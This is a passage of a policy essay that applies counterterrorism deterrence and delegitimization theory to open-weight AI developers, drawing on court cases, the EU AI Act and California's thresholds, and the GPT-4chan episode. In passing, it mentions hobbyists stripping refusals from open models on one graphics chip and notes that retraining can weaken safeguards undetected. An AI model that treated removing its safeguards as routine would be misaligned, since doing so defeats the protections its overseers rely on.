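The researcher hopes for a little recognition and could lose a good job. A 5% chance of punishment is enough to stop her, because she expects to lose 10 and gain only 5. The advocate cares far more about the release and has no comparable job to lose. Even certain punishment would not stop him, because he would lose 100 and expect to gain 200.

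Modest threats could therefore deter many open developers. Most of them have something to lose besides the release, and a small chance of losing it can matter even if they don't value it very highly. Hobbyists are harder to predict. They gain little from the release, but if a pseudonym brings their chance of punishment close to zero, even a severe penalty won't have much effect. Deterring most developers may not achieve much anyway, because one who goes ahead may be enough to make a dangerous model available to everyone.

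### When a threat stops too much

Suppose the government now raises the penalty to deter the advocate too. Either of them would lose 500 if punished, and anyone who breaks the ban has a 50% chance of getting caught. The advocate expects to lose 250, more than the 200 he expects to gain, so he gives up.

The researcher has also finished a different model, which the ban doesn't cover. She expects to gain 5 from releasing it, but thinks there is a 2% chance that officials will mistake it for the banned kind. Under the old penalty, that risk gave her an expected loss of 4, so she would have released the model. The new penalty raises the expected loss to 10, so she doesn't release it, even though it may be useful.

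This is over-deterrence, in which a threat discourages conduct that the state didn't want to stop. It matters much less in counterterrorism, because nothing of value is lost if a frightened bomber also gives up a second bombing. Trager and Zagorcheva worry about retaliation that kills bystanders and radicalizes moderates, but that harm comes from carrying out a threat badly. A threat against a lawful developer can do harm even if no one carries it out.

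Open developers may be particularly easy to over-deter because they keep so little of the value they create. If 10,000 people would have used the researcher's model to translate letters from the tax office, their benefit isn't part of the 5 she expects to gain, so she may abandon a release that is worth far more to the public than to her. For the same reason, she may ignore the harm that strangers do with her model, which supports keeping some threat in place.

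### What legal threats did to security researchers

Security researchers offer some evidence of how lawful experts respond to legal risk. They look for flaws in other people's software and devices, often without asking the manufacturer. In the United States, they may face claims under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which penalizes unauthorized access to computers, or the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which restricts breaking the digital locks on copyrighted works. Gamero-Garrido, Savage and colleagues noted in *Quantifying the Pressure of Legal Risks on Third-party Vulnerability Research* that the well-known legal actions against researchers provided only anecdotal evidence.

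Later evidence is mixed. In *Under Pressure*, Doe and Whittaker (2026) ran a pilot survey of security researchers and journalists. Half had received at least one legal threat, but most of those who received threats of any kind didn't retract or change their work. The survey may understate the effect of threats, because people who had already given up such work were probably less likely to take part. Doe and Whittaker still think threats can have a chilling effect, meaning that people avoid lawful activity because they fear the consequences.

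An earlier survey for the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a US government agency, suggests that legal risk can change what researchers do without stopping them. It covered 414 researchers, about half of whom worked independently, according to FedScoop. Sixty percent cited the threat of legal action as a reason they might not work with a manufacturer when disclosing a flaw. Threatpost's *Bug Hunters Prefer Communication Over Compensation* reports that the NTIA concluded this fear wasn't a barrier in itself but could lead researchers to disclose flaws in ways they wouldn't otherwise choose. A manufacturer that threatens researchers to protect its product may therefore learn about flaws after others do. A government could have the same problem if open developers stopped telling officials about dangerous abilities they had found in their models.

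Interviews give a better sense of what people quietly give up. Some researchers pass their findings through intermediaries, while others don't publish them, according to Help Net Security's *How security researchers deal with risks stemming from their activities*. In Lawfare, one researcher describes how political pressure on a university led to layoffs and the closure of whole research programs. Such accounts can't show how common these experiences are. For example, in *Research on legal risk experiences*, Park asked for volunteers who had faced legal risk or at least had to think seriously about it, so people who had never worried about it had little reason to reply.

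Many threats against security researchers come from companies whose products they have found flaws in. A government rule on AI releases could be clearer and more predictable than a letter from a manufacturer's lawyer. But the penalties could be heavier, and a university might give in sooner to the government that funds it than to a company.

### Two datasets withdrawn in 2023

Two withdrawals from 2023 are closer to open AI development, although both involved training data rather than model weights. LAION, a German nonprofit, had published LAION-5B, a list of links to nearly 6 billion captioned images that developers used to train image generators. In December 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that more than 3,000 of the links appeared to lead to images of child sexual abuse. LAION took the whole dataset offline and published a version with 2,236 links removed in August 2024.

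LAION's response shows that an organization working under its own name may withdraw a release quickly when it learns that part of it is illegal, but it doesn't show how much deterrence contributed. Possessing such images is a serious crime, but LAION also had obvious moral reasons to act, and it was responding to a research report rather than a prosecutor. It is also unclear whether LAION was over-deterred. Researchers lost official access to billions of links for about eight months because of a problem with roughly one in every 2 million, but leaving the dataset up during the cleaning would have kept the links to illegal images in circulation.

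In 2020, the independent developer Shawn Presser compiled Books3, a dataset containing the text of nearly 200,000 books, many still under copyright. He did so partly to let people outside the big companies train models on books too. The Rights Alliance, a Danish anti-piracy group, demanded its removal, and the site hosting the dataset took it down in August 2023. Copies remained available elsewhere, and Meta had already used Books3 to train its first Llama model.

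The removal shows that a legal demand can work on a host, who may care less about a file than its creator does. It is much weaker evidence of whether the demand deterred developers from training on pirated books, because those who still did so had good reason to keep quiet. In *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI*, some developers describe filtering their data and using separate licenses for different parts of a release to comply with copyright law. Legal pressure seems to have changed how these developers worked without stopping their work. Some of that change may be what copyright law is for, so a withdrawal or restriction isn't over-deterrence just because developers would have preferred to avoid it.

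### Moving abroad

Developers can also respond to a threat by leaving. The foundation that governs RISC-V, an open standard for designing computer chips, moved its legal home from the United States to Switzerland in 2020. The United States hadn't restricted the standard, but the foundation moved because some members abroad worried that American trade restrictions might one day cut them off.

An AI company would find it harder to move abroad than a foundation that maintains a standard, because it might have to relocate staff and find new investors. It would still have to obey the rules of any country where it wanted to sell. A small group that rents computers online could leave more easily, and a hobbyist might only need to upload his work to a site in another country. A government that drove these developers out would lose their research and much of its influence over them, while people at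 home could still download their models.

Broad threats can also unite people who would otherwise disagree. Trager and Zagorcheva warn that a state that attacks every terrorist group alike gives the less dangerous groups a reason to cooperate with the most dangerous. Something similar, though entirely lawful, may have happened in 2026, when 235 companies signed Jensen Huang's open letter. They probably don't agree about how open the most dangerous models should be, but they could agree to oppose restrictions.

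Trager and Zagorcheva suggest that a state facing several groups should threaten to concentrate on whichever proves most dangerous, so that each has a reason to be less violent than the others. A government could similarly reserve its penalties for models with a few clearly defined abilities and tell everyone else they have nothing to fear. In the invented example, suppose a clearer rule lowered the researcher's estimate of her chance of being punished by mistake from 2% to 0.5%. Her expected loss would fall from 10 to 2.5, so she would release her lawful model. The advocate would still face the full penalty for releasing a banned one.

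## Can a threat against lawful work be credible?

Inventing a clearer rule was easy in that example, but a real government would have to write one and defend it in court. Counterterrorism theorists rarely had to think about this, because a bomber already knows that bombing a train is a crime. Publishing an AI model is usually legal, so a government that wants to punish some releases has to tell developers beforehand which ones.

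### Where would the line go?

Trager and Zagorcheva's first condition for deterrence is that the actor understands the threat. If developers can't tell which releases the state will punish, some will avoid anything that might count and others will assume their own model is fine, so neither group's decisions will depend on which releases the state meant to deter.

Hendrycks and colleagues would draw the line at models as capable as an expert virologist, but someone would still have to choose the test, decide whether the model may search the internet while taking it, and decide what happens if a model fails at release but passes after a hobbyist retrains it. A limit on computing power is easier to apply because a developer can estimate how many operations a training run used, but the size of a run is only an indirect measure of danger.

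American constitutional law has a similar condition. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court said that a criminal law is too vague if it doesn't give an ordinary person fair notice of what it prohibits, or if it has so few standards that it invites discriminatory enforcement. The Court had earlier struck down laws against "annoying" or "indecent" conduct, and a vagrancy law that covered "persons who use juggling". A ban on "irresponsible" AI releases might well fail for the same reason.

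The legal test is easier to pass than the practical one, though. The justices added that people whose conduct a law clearly covers can't escape it by pointing to less clear cases. So a ban on virologist-level models could survive in court if the defendant's model was far above the ban's threshold, while developers with borderline models would still have to guess whether the ban covered them.

### Coordinated help and independent work

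*Holder* concerned a law that makes it a crime to give "material support" to a foreign group that the US government has designated as terrorist. Material support includes training and expert advice as well as weapons and lodging. The Humanitarian Law Project, an American nonprofit, wanted to teach members of the Kurdistan Workers' Party (PKK) to settle disputes peacefully through international law and to petition the United Nations. It argued that it did not intend to help the PKK commit violence.

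The government won *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* 6 to 3, according to SCOTUSblog. Prosecutors only had to show that a supporter knew about the group's designation or its terrorism, not that the supporter wanted to further the terrorism. The Supreme Court reasoned that even peaceful help can free a group's resources for violence and make it look more legitimate, which helps it recruit and raise money. But the Court read the law as covering only help that someone coordinates with a designated group, such as the PKK, or gives under its direction, so people can still campaign for the PKK's cause on their own.

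By that reasoning, a developer who retrained a model at a designated group's request could probably face prosecution. But a developer who publishes a model for everyone isn't coordinating with a terrorist who happens to download it, so the material-support law probably doesn't apply. The law also draws an unusually clear line because the government publishes the names of the groups it has designated, whereas developers have no similar list of models that are too dangerous to release.

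Lawful developers can ask a court to review a threat before the government carries it out. The US Supreme Court agreed to hear *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* partly because the plaintiffs faced "a credible threat of prosecution". The government had by then charged about 150 people under the law against material support for terrorist groups. A government that convinced open developers it would prosecute them might therefore give them grounds to sue. The *Holder* plaintiffs lost, but only after 12 years of litigation.

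Some counterterrorism advice would be useless against lawful AI developers. To keep terrorists from acquiring weapons of mass destruction, Davis and Jenkins proposed that the United States threaten any state or organization that even tolerated such efforts within its borders, and make clear that it would lower its standards of evidence when assigning guilt. The government can't credibly threaten the Allen Institute with a lower standard of evidence, because the institute's lawyers would ask a judge to throw out the case.

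### When a stranger misuses the model

A government could hold a developer liable after someone uses its model to cause harm, instead of defining in advance what is prohibited. But courts have been reluctant to hold companies liable for harm that people cause with widely available services.

In 2017 a gunman acting for the Islamic State (ISIS) killed 39 people in an Istanbul nightclub. The family of one victim sued Facebook, Twitter and Google under a law that lets American victims claim damages from anyone who aids an act of international terrorism "by knowingly providing substantial assistance". They argued that the companies knew ISIS was using their platforms to recruit and raise money, and that the companies' algorithms recommended ISIS material to users.

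In *Twitter, Inc. v. Taamneh* (2023), the Supreme Court unanimously rejected a family's claim that social media companies were liable for aiding an ISIS attack. The companies would have been liable only if they had consciously and culpably taken part in the attack. The family hadn't alleged that the attacker used the platforms to plan it, or that the companies treated ISIS differently from other users. The justices noted that courts hadn't traditionally blamed people for merely delivering mail that helped criminals. The Free Speech Center at Middle Tennessee State University quotes a similar comparison with phone companies, which wouldn't normally be considered to aid a drug deal even if their conference calls made it easier.

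An open developer could argue that it too offers the same thing to everyone and has no special relationship with the attacker. But the justices saw the family's complaint as mostly about a failure to remove users, whereas publishing weights is a deliberate act. The ruling also interprets only one terrorism law, so a victim could try suing under ordinary negligence law, which doesn't require the developer to have known about the attack. Justice Jackson wrote separately to stress the decision's limits, according to the Transnational Litigation Blog's *Supreme Court Finds Tech Companies Not Liable for Terrorism*.

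The Supreme Court was similarly cautious about copyright in March 2026, as the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026) explains. A jury had ordered Cox, an internet provider, to pay music companies $1 billion after it kept serving customers who were repeatedly reported for downloading music illegally. The Court reversed the verdict because Cox hadn't intended its service to be used for piracy. A plaintiff can prove that intent only by showing that a company encouraged infringement or tailored its service to infringement.

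They relied on two older cases about technology with both lawful and unlawful uses. In 1984 the Court protected the maker of a video recorder because people could use it for lawful purposes, such as watching a program later. In 2005 it held the file-sharing company Grokster liable because it had encouraged users to infringe. A general-purpose AI model resembles the recorder, while a model that someone has retrained to write ransomware and advertised to criminals is closer to Grokster. The Congressional Research Service expects the decision to make it harder to hold AI companies liable when users infringe copyright, but the decision doesn't settle whether companies are liable when users build weapons.

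Even if the law didn't require intent, a victim would usually have to show that the attack would have failed without the model. In an invented example, attacks on hospital networks succeed 40% of the time without a certain model and 60% with it. Of every 100 attacks that use the model, 60 succeed, but 40 would have succeeded anyway, so only 20 of the 60 successful attacks, or one in three, depended on the model.

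Civil courts usually ask whether the defendant's conduct more likely than not caused the harm. If attackers' success rates were the only evidence, the victim would have to show that the model more than doubled the attacker's chance of success. But a government would still have good reason to worry about 20 more successful attacks in every 100. Causation gets harder to prove as more developers publish similar models, because each can argue that the attacker would have used another one. The attacker may also have run a modified copy on his own computer, leaving the original developer no record of what he asked.

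Legislators could shift the burden of proof by presuming a developer partly responsible, as Hendrycks and colleagues suggest, or they could punish the release itself, whether or not anyone misuses the model. The second option would leave prosecutors with much less to prove, but it would punish developers for publishing.

### Is publishing a model speech?

The United States has tried to restrict published software before. In 1991 the programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a free program for encrypting email, and copies soon spread abroad. American export rules treated strong encryption as a weapon, so federal prosecutors investigated him for about three years before dropping the case in 1996 without charging him. By then MIT Press had published PGP's source code as a book. People abroad could scan the pages and turn the code back into a working program.

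Trager and Zagorcheva warn that if an adversary believes a state won't follow through on its threats, that reputation is hard to change. They suggest bin Laden may have drawn this conclusion from American withdrawals from Lebanon and Somalia. Prosecutors didn't explain why they dropped the Zimmermann case, but other programmers could reasonably have taken encryption controls less seriously afterward.

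Courts then began to treat source code as speech. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice*, a mathematician challenged a rule requiring him to get a license before publishing an encryption program online. A federal appeals panel ruled in 1999 that his source code was expression and that the licensing system was an unlawful prior restraint (a requirement to get official permission before speaking). The decision isn't binding precedent, because the court withdrew it so that more judges could rehear the case, and the government loosened its rules before the case could be reheard.

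In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a law professor wanted to post encryption programs on his website. An appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. It also accepted that the government may have an interest in regulating what code does when it runs, and sent the case back to a lower court. In 2001 a different appeals court agreed that code can be speech but upheld an order that stopped a website from posting a program for unlocking DVDs. Prosecutors have since charged programmers behind Tornado Cash, a tool for hiding the source of cryptocurrency.

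No American court appears to have decided whether publishing model weights is protected speech. Developers can argue that researchers learn from weights and build on one another's models, much as programmers do with source code. A government can reply that nobody writes weights by hand or reads them for their message, and that most people download them to run the model. In 2025, at an early stage of a case about a chatbot, a federal judge in Florida declined to treat the chatbot's output as speech. The two questions are related, but a court could protect either weights or output without protecting the other.

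First Amendment protection for model weights wouldn't make every restriction on them unlawful. The teaching that the *Holder* plaintiffs planned was clearly speech, and the government could still ban it. But that case involved help for groups with long records of violence, including the PKK, in whose insurgency more than 22,000 people had reportedly died. The Supreme Court deferred to Congress and the State Department on the extent to which outside help would strengthen those groups. A government defending a ban on a new AI model would probably have to rely more on predictions and test results.

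This uncertainty weakens the threat because the government could lose in court. One developer's victory could protect everyone else who wanted to release a similar model, whereas a failed raid on a terrorist cell doesn't make the next bombing legal. Prosecutors might therefore avoid a test case unless they were confident of winning, and developers might notice their reluctance.

### What a state can promise in return

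A threat also needs a credible promise, which Davis and Jenkins doubted the United States could make to groups it was trying to eradicate. The earlier rule for when someone refrains, *qC* > *pB*, leaves out that problem by assuming that anyone who refrains goes unpunished. If *r* is the chance that the state punishes him anyway, he refrains only when

(*q* − *r*)*C* > *pB*.

Suppose a developer expects to gain 20 from acting but would face a 50% chance of a punishment that he counts as a loss of 100. If giving up would make him safe, it would reduce his expected loss by 50, which is more than enough to stop him. If he would still face a 40% chance of punishment after giving up, it would reduce his expected loss by only 10, so he goes ahead. A harsher punishment helps only if the state can still distinguish people who comply from people who don't.

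A state should find it easier to make a believable promise to open developers, because it usually wants most of their research to continue. It could offer a safe harbor, which protects developers from liability if they meet certain conditions, such as testing a model for a few dangerous abilities and keeping the results. This would reassure the salaried researcher in the earlier example, who feared being punished by mistake.

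The Digital Millennium Copyright Act already gives internet companies safe harbors. To qualify, a company must, among other conditions, have and reasonably carry out a policy of cutting off repeat copyright infringers. The internet provider Cox couldn't use this protection because it had no adequate policy, but it later won on other grounds. According to the Congressional Research Service, Justice Sotomayor agreed that Cox should win but thought the majority's rule was too narrow, and she warned that internet providers now had little reason to meet the safe harbor conditions.

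Open developers could react the same way. If courts rarely hold them liable for what strangers do with a model, protection from liability isn't worth much, and a company might decide not to pay for expensive tests to earn it. A government might have to offer something else that it could later withdraw, such as computing time or public contracts.

### How the Moro Islamic Liberation Front accepted a deal

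Trager and Zagorcheva find such a promise in the southern Philippines, where the Moro Islamic Liberation Front (MILF) was fighting for greater autonomy for the region's Muslims. Government troops captured its main base in 2000, but the group kept fighting. It had cooperated with al-Qaida and with Jemaah Islamiah, a Southeast Asian militant network. According to intelligence sources, Osama bin Laden had asked the MILF to let foreign fighters train at one of its camps, and it had agreed to do so.

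The MILF cared most about how the southern Philippines was governed, while the United States cared much more about al-Qaida, which left room for a deal. After September 11, the American and Philippine governments threatened to add the MILF to the US list of foreign terrorist organizations, which would have made it harder for the group to raise money abroad. The American ambassador also warned that the MILF's region would lose $30 million in aid unless the group cut its links with Jemaah Islamiah. Meanwhile, the Philippine government kept negotiating over autonomy.

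In November 2002 the MILF promised to help arrest about 100 suspected members of al-Qaida and Jemaah Islamiah. It later gave the Philippine military intelligence on other militants, including some of its own former members. Neither government had met all the MILF's demands, but each could offer it something and later take it back. The MILF could give up its foreign allies without giving up its cause.

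Trager and Zagorcheva contrast the MILF deal with the use of force against Abu Sayyaf, a smaller group that mostly kidnapped people for ransom. In 2002, about 1,300 American troops and more than 3,000 Philippine soldiers took part in an operation that killed several hundred of its members. Most of the leaders survived, and the group moved to another island and carried out more bombings. The comparison favors the MILF deal, but the two groups had very different aims, so the choice of strategy may not explain all of the difference in outcomes.

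The MILF's change of policy after September 11 is fairly good evidence that pressure worked. The peace talks are weaker evidence because they had begun earlier, and Trager and Zagorcheva say they can only speculate about how much the threats helped. The peace process also faltered after they wrote. In 2008 the Philippine Supreme Court blocked a draft agreement on territory, and some MILF commanders returned to fighting. But the two sides signed a peace agreement in 2014, and MILF leaders took charge of a new autonomous government in 2019.

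A government could offer open developers a similar bargain, letting them keep publishing most models if they held back a few dangerous ones. It would have similar trouble keeping its word, because a regulator who promises to leave a developer alone can't necessarily stop a court, a later government or a private plaintiff from acting against that developer.

### Europe's exemptions for open models

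The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, makes open developers an offer of this kind. Under Article 53, companies that supply general-purpose AI models must write technical documentation for regulators and give information to businesses that build on their models. Open-source developers are exempt from both duties if they publish the model's weights and information about its design and use, and their license lets people use, change and share the model freely. They still need a policy for complying with copyright law and must publish a summary of their training data.

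The exemption doesn't cover models with "systemic risk", which roughly means that their advanced capabilities could cause harm on a large scale. Under Article 51, a model is presumed to have systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP, or arithmetic operations. The developer then has two weeks to notify the European Commission, but can argue that the model doesn't have systemic risk. The Commission can also classify a model as having systemic risk if its training used less computing power.

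Under the EU AI Act, open developers of models with systemic risk must write the same documentation as closed ones. Article 55 also requires them to test their models, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and maintain good cybersecurity. The Act doesn't automatically stop them from publishing the weights. These duties began to apply in August 2025, and the Act's timetable allows the Commission to issue fines from August 2026. A fine can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. Companies have until August 2027 to comply for models that were on the market before August 2025.

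Developers can therefore know most of the terms in advance, and they lose some privileges if they cross the threshold. This resembles the accommodation offered to the MILF, but the MILF could keep its benefits by changing its behavior, whereas the Act decides who loses the exemption mainly by a model's capabilities and size. A careful developer loses the exemption if it trains a very large model, even though a careless developer with a smaller model may keep it. The exemption may also matter little to a big company that writes most of the documentation anyway.

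The Commission's July 2025 guidance narrows the offer for some companies and widens it for hobbyists. A license that forbids commercial use doesn't qualify as open source, so Alibaba's limits on its largest Qwen model would probably disqualify it. Someone who modifies a model generally takes on its developer's duties only after using more than a third of the computing power that went into the original. A hobbyist who removes a model's refusals on one graphics chip will use far less than that.

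### Concentrating on the most dangerous

Trager and Zagorcheva advise concentrating on the most dangerous group, partly because retaliation takes spies, soldiers and diplomatic effort. A state that can credibly threaten one group may not be able to credibly threaten ten. Regulators also have limited staff, and legislators have used size thresholds to focus regulators' attention. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, sets its threshold at ten times the computing power at which the European Union presumes that a model poses systemic risk.

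| | EU AI Act | California's act |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power used in training | More than 10^25 FLOP | More than 10^26 FLOP |
| Other test | The Commission can add models below the line | The heaviest duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million |
| Main duties | Testing, reducing risks, reporting incidents | Publishing a safety framework, reporting incidents |
| Automatic ban on open release | No | No |
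| Highest penalty | 3% of revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation |

These laws concentrate on large models, which aren't always the most dangerous. A common estimate of training compute is six times the number of parameters (the values in a model's weights) active at each step, times the number of training tokens. DeepSeek reported 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens for V3, the model from which it made R1. That gives about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of the European threshold. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B used about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the European threshold but below California's. Yet R1 soon overtook Llama as the most prominent open model.

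California's governor, Gavin Newsom, raised a similar concern in 2024 when he vetoed an earlier bill. The bill would have barred developers from releasing certain large models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. He argued that smaller, specialized models could be just as dangerous and that the bill might give people a false sense of security.

A fixed threshold also lacks the pressure that Trager and Zagorcheva's proposal puts on each group to look less dangerous than the others. One AI company's restraint gives its rivals no reason to hold back. Several companies could cross the threshold in the same month, and regulators would have to deal with all of them at once.

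Legislators could copy the original idea by punishing whoever released the most dangerous open model each year. But AI companies compete to have the most capable model, and in fields such as hacking, that may also be the most dangerous one. The penalty would have to outweigh the customers and investors a company attracts by being first. Developers also couldn't know on release day whether a rival would publish something worse the following week. Trager and Zagorcheva want terrorists to face that kind of uncertainty, but American courts expect the law to give defendants fair notice. So a state can follow the advice to save its resources for the worst cases, but it probably can't make lawful developers compete to look harmless.

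### Threats across borders

The threat of a European fine may mean little to a developer with no customers in Europe. The AI Act generally requires developers from outside the EU to appoint a representative there, which gives European regulators someone local to deal with, but it exempts open-source developers unless their models pose systemic risk. Other developers may leave part of the market. Meta's license for Llama 4 didn't grant rights to its multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, to people living in the EU or companies based there.

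American officials can easily investigate a developer in Seattle, but the developer can invoke the First Amendment in court. A foreign company operating abroad generally can't claim that protection, but, like Moonshot, it may be out of American prosecutors' reach.

Trager and Zagorcheva describe a case in which the United States could find its target but didn't gain custody of him. In 1985 Palestinian militants hijacked the cruise ship *Achille Lauro*. Italian authorities captured the hijackers but released the leader of the group responsible, and the United States was unwilling to accept the diplomatic consequences of making Italy act differently. After September 11, the United States put far more effort into pursuing terrorists abroad. It might make a similar effort against a foreign AI developer after investigators traced a catastrophe to a particular model, but a developer in Beijing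 has much less reason to expect that effort before such a catastrophe.

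## Can open AI development be made disreputable, as terrorism was?

Delegitimization means weakening an actor's justification for what it does. It appealed to counterterrorism theorists partly because it can influence people who don't fear punishment. It could also influence lawful developers who have little reason to fear punishment, if someone they respect disapproves. A government that can't prosecute a developer in Beijing, for example, might still hope that others will disapprove of a dangerous release.

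### How delegitimization is meant to work

Most terrorists want to believe what they do is right. Al-Qaida, for example, relied on religious rulings that treated a suicide bomber as a martyr, although Islamic law forbids suicide. A delegitimization campaign starts by finding a belief like this, without which the violence would be hard to justify. Someone the audience trusts then disputes it in public. If the argument catches on, people have more reason not to take part. A recruit may fear he is committing a sin, his family may be ashamed of him, and a shopkeeper who used to give money may stop.

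In *Conceptualizing Deterrence of Terrorism in the Era of Strategic Competition*, Sin (2024) credits the political scientist Alex Wilner with formulating this approach in 2011. In *Delegitimizing al-Qaida*, Long and Wilner (2014) apply it to what they call al-Qaida's metanarrative, the overarching story the group uses to attract recruits. They think the United States and its allies can make that story less persuasive by attacking the ideas behind it.

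Militants are easier to dissuade from a tactic if they already have scruples about it. Hamas sent suicide bombers against civilians, yet one of its leaders, Ismail Abu Shanab, said that using poison was contrary to Islamic teaching. A critic trying to discourage chemical attacks can appeal to that belief without having to persuade Hamas to give up violence altogether.

Under Trager and Zagorcheva's definition of deterrence, making an activity disreputable is only persuasion unless the state itself imposes a penalty. A government can lift a sanction when a group complies, but it can't offer forgiveness in a bargain, because it can't order clerics and neighbors to forgive.

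### Dr. Fadl changes his mind

Sayyid Imam al-Sharif, better known as Dr. Fadl, was a mentor to Ayman al-Zawahiri, al-Qaida's second-in-command. The American Interest's *Ending al Qaeda* (2011) credits him with the first canon of modern jihad. In 2007 he published a series of articles from an Egyptian prison that rejected much of what al-Qaida was doing. He forbade declaring other Muslims apostates in order to kill them, and killing non-Muslims in Muslim countries.

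Salman al-Awdah, a Saudi cleric, also turned on the group in 2007, when he went on television and blamed Osama bin Laden for an enormous number of deaths. *The Decline of al Qaeda*, in Maclean's, recounts that the criticism was awkward because bin Laden had once given al-Awdah's imprisonment as a reason for attacking Americans. Al-Awdah said he was addressing bin Laden's followers and didn't expect to change bin Laden's own mind.

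Al-Qaida's leaders took the criticism seriously. Al-Zawahiri wrote a long reply to Dr. Fadl, and by 2008 the group was spending about half its airtime defending its legitimacy. But this doesn't show that fewer people joined. Al-Zawahiri could also point out that Dr. Fadl was writing from an Egyptian prison, which gave sympathizers a reason to doubt that he meant what he wrote.

In opinion polls, the share of Jordanians who thought suicide attacks were often or sometimes justified fell from 57% in May 2005 to 29%, according to Cambridge University Press' *Al Qaida Today* (2009). Pollsters had recorded that fall by 2006, before Dr. Fadl published his articles, so the articles couldn't have caused it. A likelier cause is al-Qaida's own violence. In November 2005, its branch in Iraq bombed hotels in Amman, Jordan's capital, and killed about 60 people, most of them Muslims.

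*Crushed in the Shadows* (Brahimi, 2010) describes how al-Qaida told the branch's leader, Abu Musab al-Zarqawi, to stop the killings that were turning Muslims against it. Al-Zawahiri wrote to him in July 2005, four months before the Amman bombings, so even a rebuke from a senior ally didn't restrain him.

In July 2008, the analyst Peter Bergen told a congressional hearing that criticism from former allies probably wouldn't break up al-Qaida in the short term, according to Secrecy News' *Ideological Conflict Puts Al Qaeda on the Defensive*. He expected its treatment of civilians to destroy it eventually. In 2026, a chapter title in The Soufan Center's *25 Years After 9/11* described global jihadism as "internally resilient". Delegitimization probably reduced sympathy for al-Qaida and forced it to justify itself, but there is little evidence that this prevented attacks.

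### Why peers matter more to developers

Delegitimization could be much stronger against open developers than it was against al-Qaida, because a developer usually can't ignore the opinions of other researchers, who may review her papers, build on her models and hire her. Committed militants can ignore most of the people who despise them, and some may take pride in outsiders' disgust.

It can also do something that an ordinary threat can't, which is to make a release earn less recognition in the first place.

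The salaried researcher in the invented example had a 0.5 chance of gaining 10 from a banned release and would lose 200 if the state punished her. If 8 of that 10 came from the respect of other researchers, and they began to see such releases as reckless, success would be worth only 2 to her and her expected gain would fall from 5 to 1. Any chance of punishment above 0.5% would then deter her, compared with 2.5% before.

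If her colleagues thought the state was being foolish, its criticism could make her a hero to them. If the value of their respect doubled to 16, success would be worth 18 and she would expect to gain 9. The state would then need a chance of punishment above 4.5% to deter her.

Researchers can also disapprove of secrecy, as OpenAI found in 2019 when it held back the largest version of GPT-2, saying that people might use it to produce fake news and spam. Many researchers accused it of exaggerating the danger and breaking with the field's habit of sharing its work. OpenAI released smaller versions in stages and the full model that November, after saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. The criticism may not have been why OpenAI released the model, but anyone thinking of withholding one could see that other researchers might criticize them for it.

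### Governments that praise openness

In *Terrorism*, Simon and Martini (2004) saw states moving toward a consensus after September 11 that terrorism violates the principles of the international community. They wanted the people whom terrorists claimed to represent to share that view. Several of the most powerful governments want more open AI development, so its critics have no similar consensus to build on.

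The Trump administration's AI Action Plan, published in July 2025, says that open models have "geostrategic value" because they could become global standards in business and research. It leaves developers to decide whether to release a model and tells the federal government to create a supportive environment for open ones. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration was more cautious under President Biden, but in July 2024 it too advised the government not to restrict open weights for now, and to watch for signs of danger instead.

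The Chinese government's "AI Plus" plan, issued in August 2025, promotes open-source AI. Özcan and colleagues add that 64 signatories endorsed open-source AI for the public in the Paris AI summit's declaration in February 2025, though the United States and Britain did not sign. Even when the White House criticized Chinese developers in July 2026, it mainly accused them of copying American models, which gives an American company no reason to be ashamed of publishing its own work.

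There are still serious arguments for holding some models back. Özcan and colleagues report broad agreement that future models will probably give substantial help to motivated people with average expertise, including in making new pathogens. They also note that well-meaning users can accidentally weaken a model's safeguards when they retrain it, and that standard tests may miss the change. They want developers to release models in tiers, with more openness for models that pass a careful risk assessment. But they found no common standard for deciding how openly to release a model, so one company can publish a model that another would consider too dangerous without breaking any rule that both accept.

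Some prominent supporters of openness accept limits. In 2024 Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, argued that open-source AI would be safer than the alternatives, but a year later he wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it chose to open-source. Critics may therefore find it easier to win agreement against releasing a few kinds of model than against open release in general.

Sin similarly distinguishes between deterring terrorism as a tactic, meaning particular activities, and as a strategy, meaning a group's reliance on terrorism to reach its goals. For open AI, deterring the tactic would mean stopping developers from releasing models that can design pathogens, and deterring the strategy would mean making them give up open release. A few activists tried the latter in September 2023, when they protested outside Meta's San Francisco office against what they called "irreversible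 proliferation". Meta published its next Llama models the following year.

### One condemned model: GPT-4chan

In June 2022 Yannic Kilcher, a machine-learning researcher with a popular YouTube channel, published a model called GPT-4chan. He made it by further training an existing open model on more than three years of posts from a section of the forum 4chan notorious for racism. He then had bots use it to write more than 30,000 posts there without telling the forum's users.

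Percy Liang and Rob Reich of Stanford University wrote a public statement condemning what Kilcher had done, and more than 300 people signed it. The statement accepted that researchers can have good reasons to train a model on hateful text, such as learning to detect it, but objected to how Kilcher had deployed this one. Like Dr. Fadl, Liang was criticizing his own side, and he had credibility with people who liked open models because he had co-founded Together AI, a company that promotes them.

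Hugging Face restricted access to the model and then blocked downloads, but people had already downloaded it more than 1,000 times, and a copy remained available through the Internet Archive. Kilcher called the project a prank and doubted that it had done much harm. He didn't become an outcast, and within a year he was helping to lead Open Assistant, an open chatbot project to which more than 13,000 volunteers contributed training data.

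The episode shows that researchers who favor openness will condemn a particular use of a model and that a website may respond within days. It is weaker evidence of whether anyone else was deterred. Releasing bots like Kilcher's didn't become common, but perhaps few people wanted to do it. Meanwhile, hobbyists kept publishing models with their refusals removed, often with "uncensored" in the name. If the signatories hoped to create a wider norm against releasing models that produce offensive text, they didn't succeed.

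### Sexual images made without consent

Far more people condemn AI-generated sexual images of real people made without their consent. This is the kind of widely shared judgment that delegitimization needs, and it has changed what some developers do.

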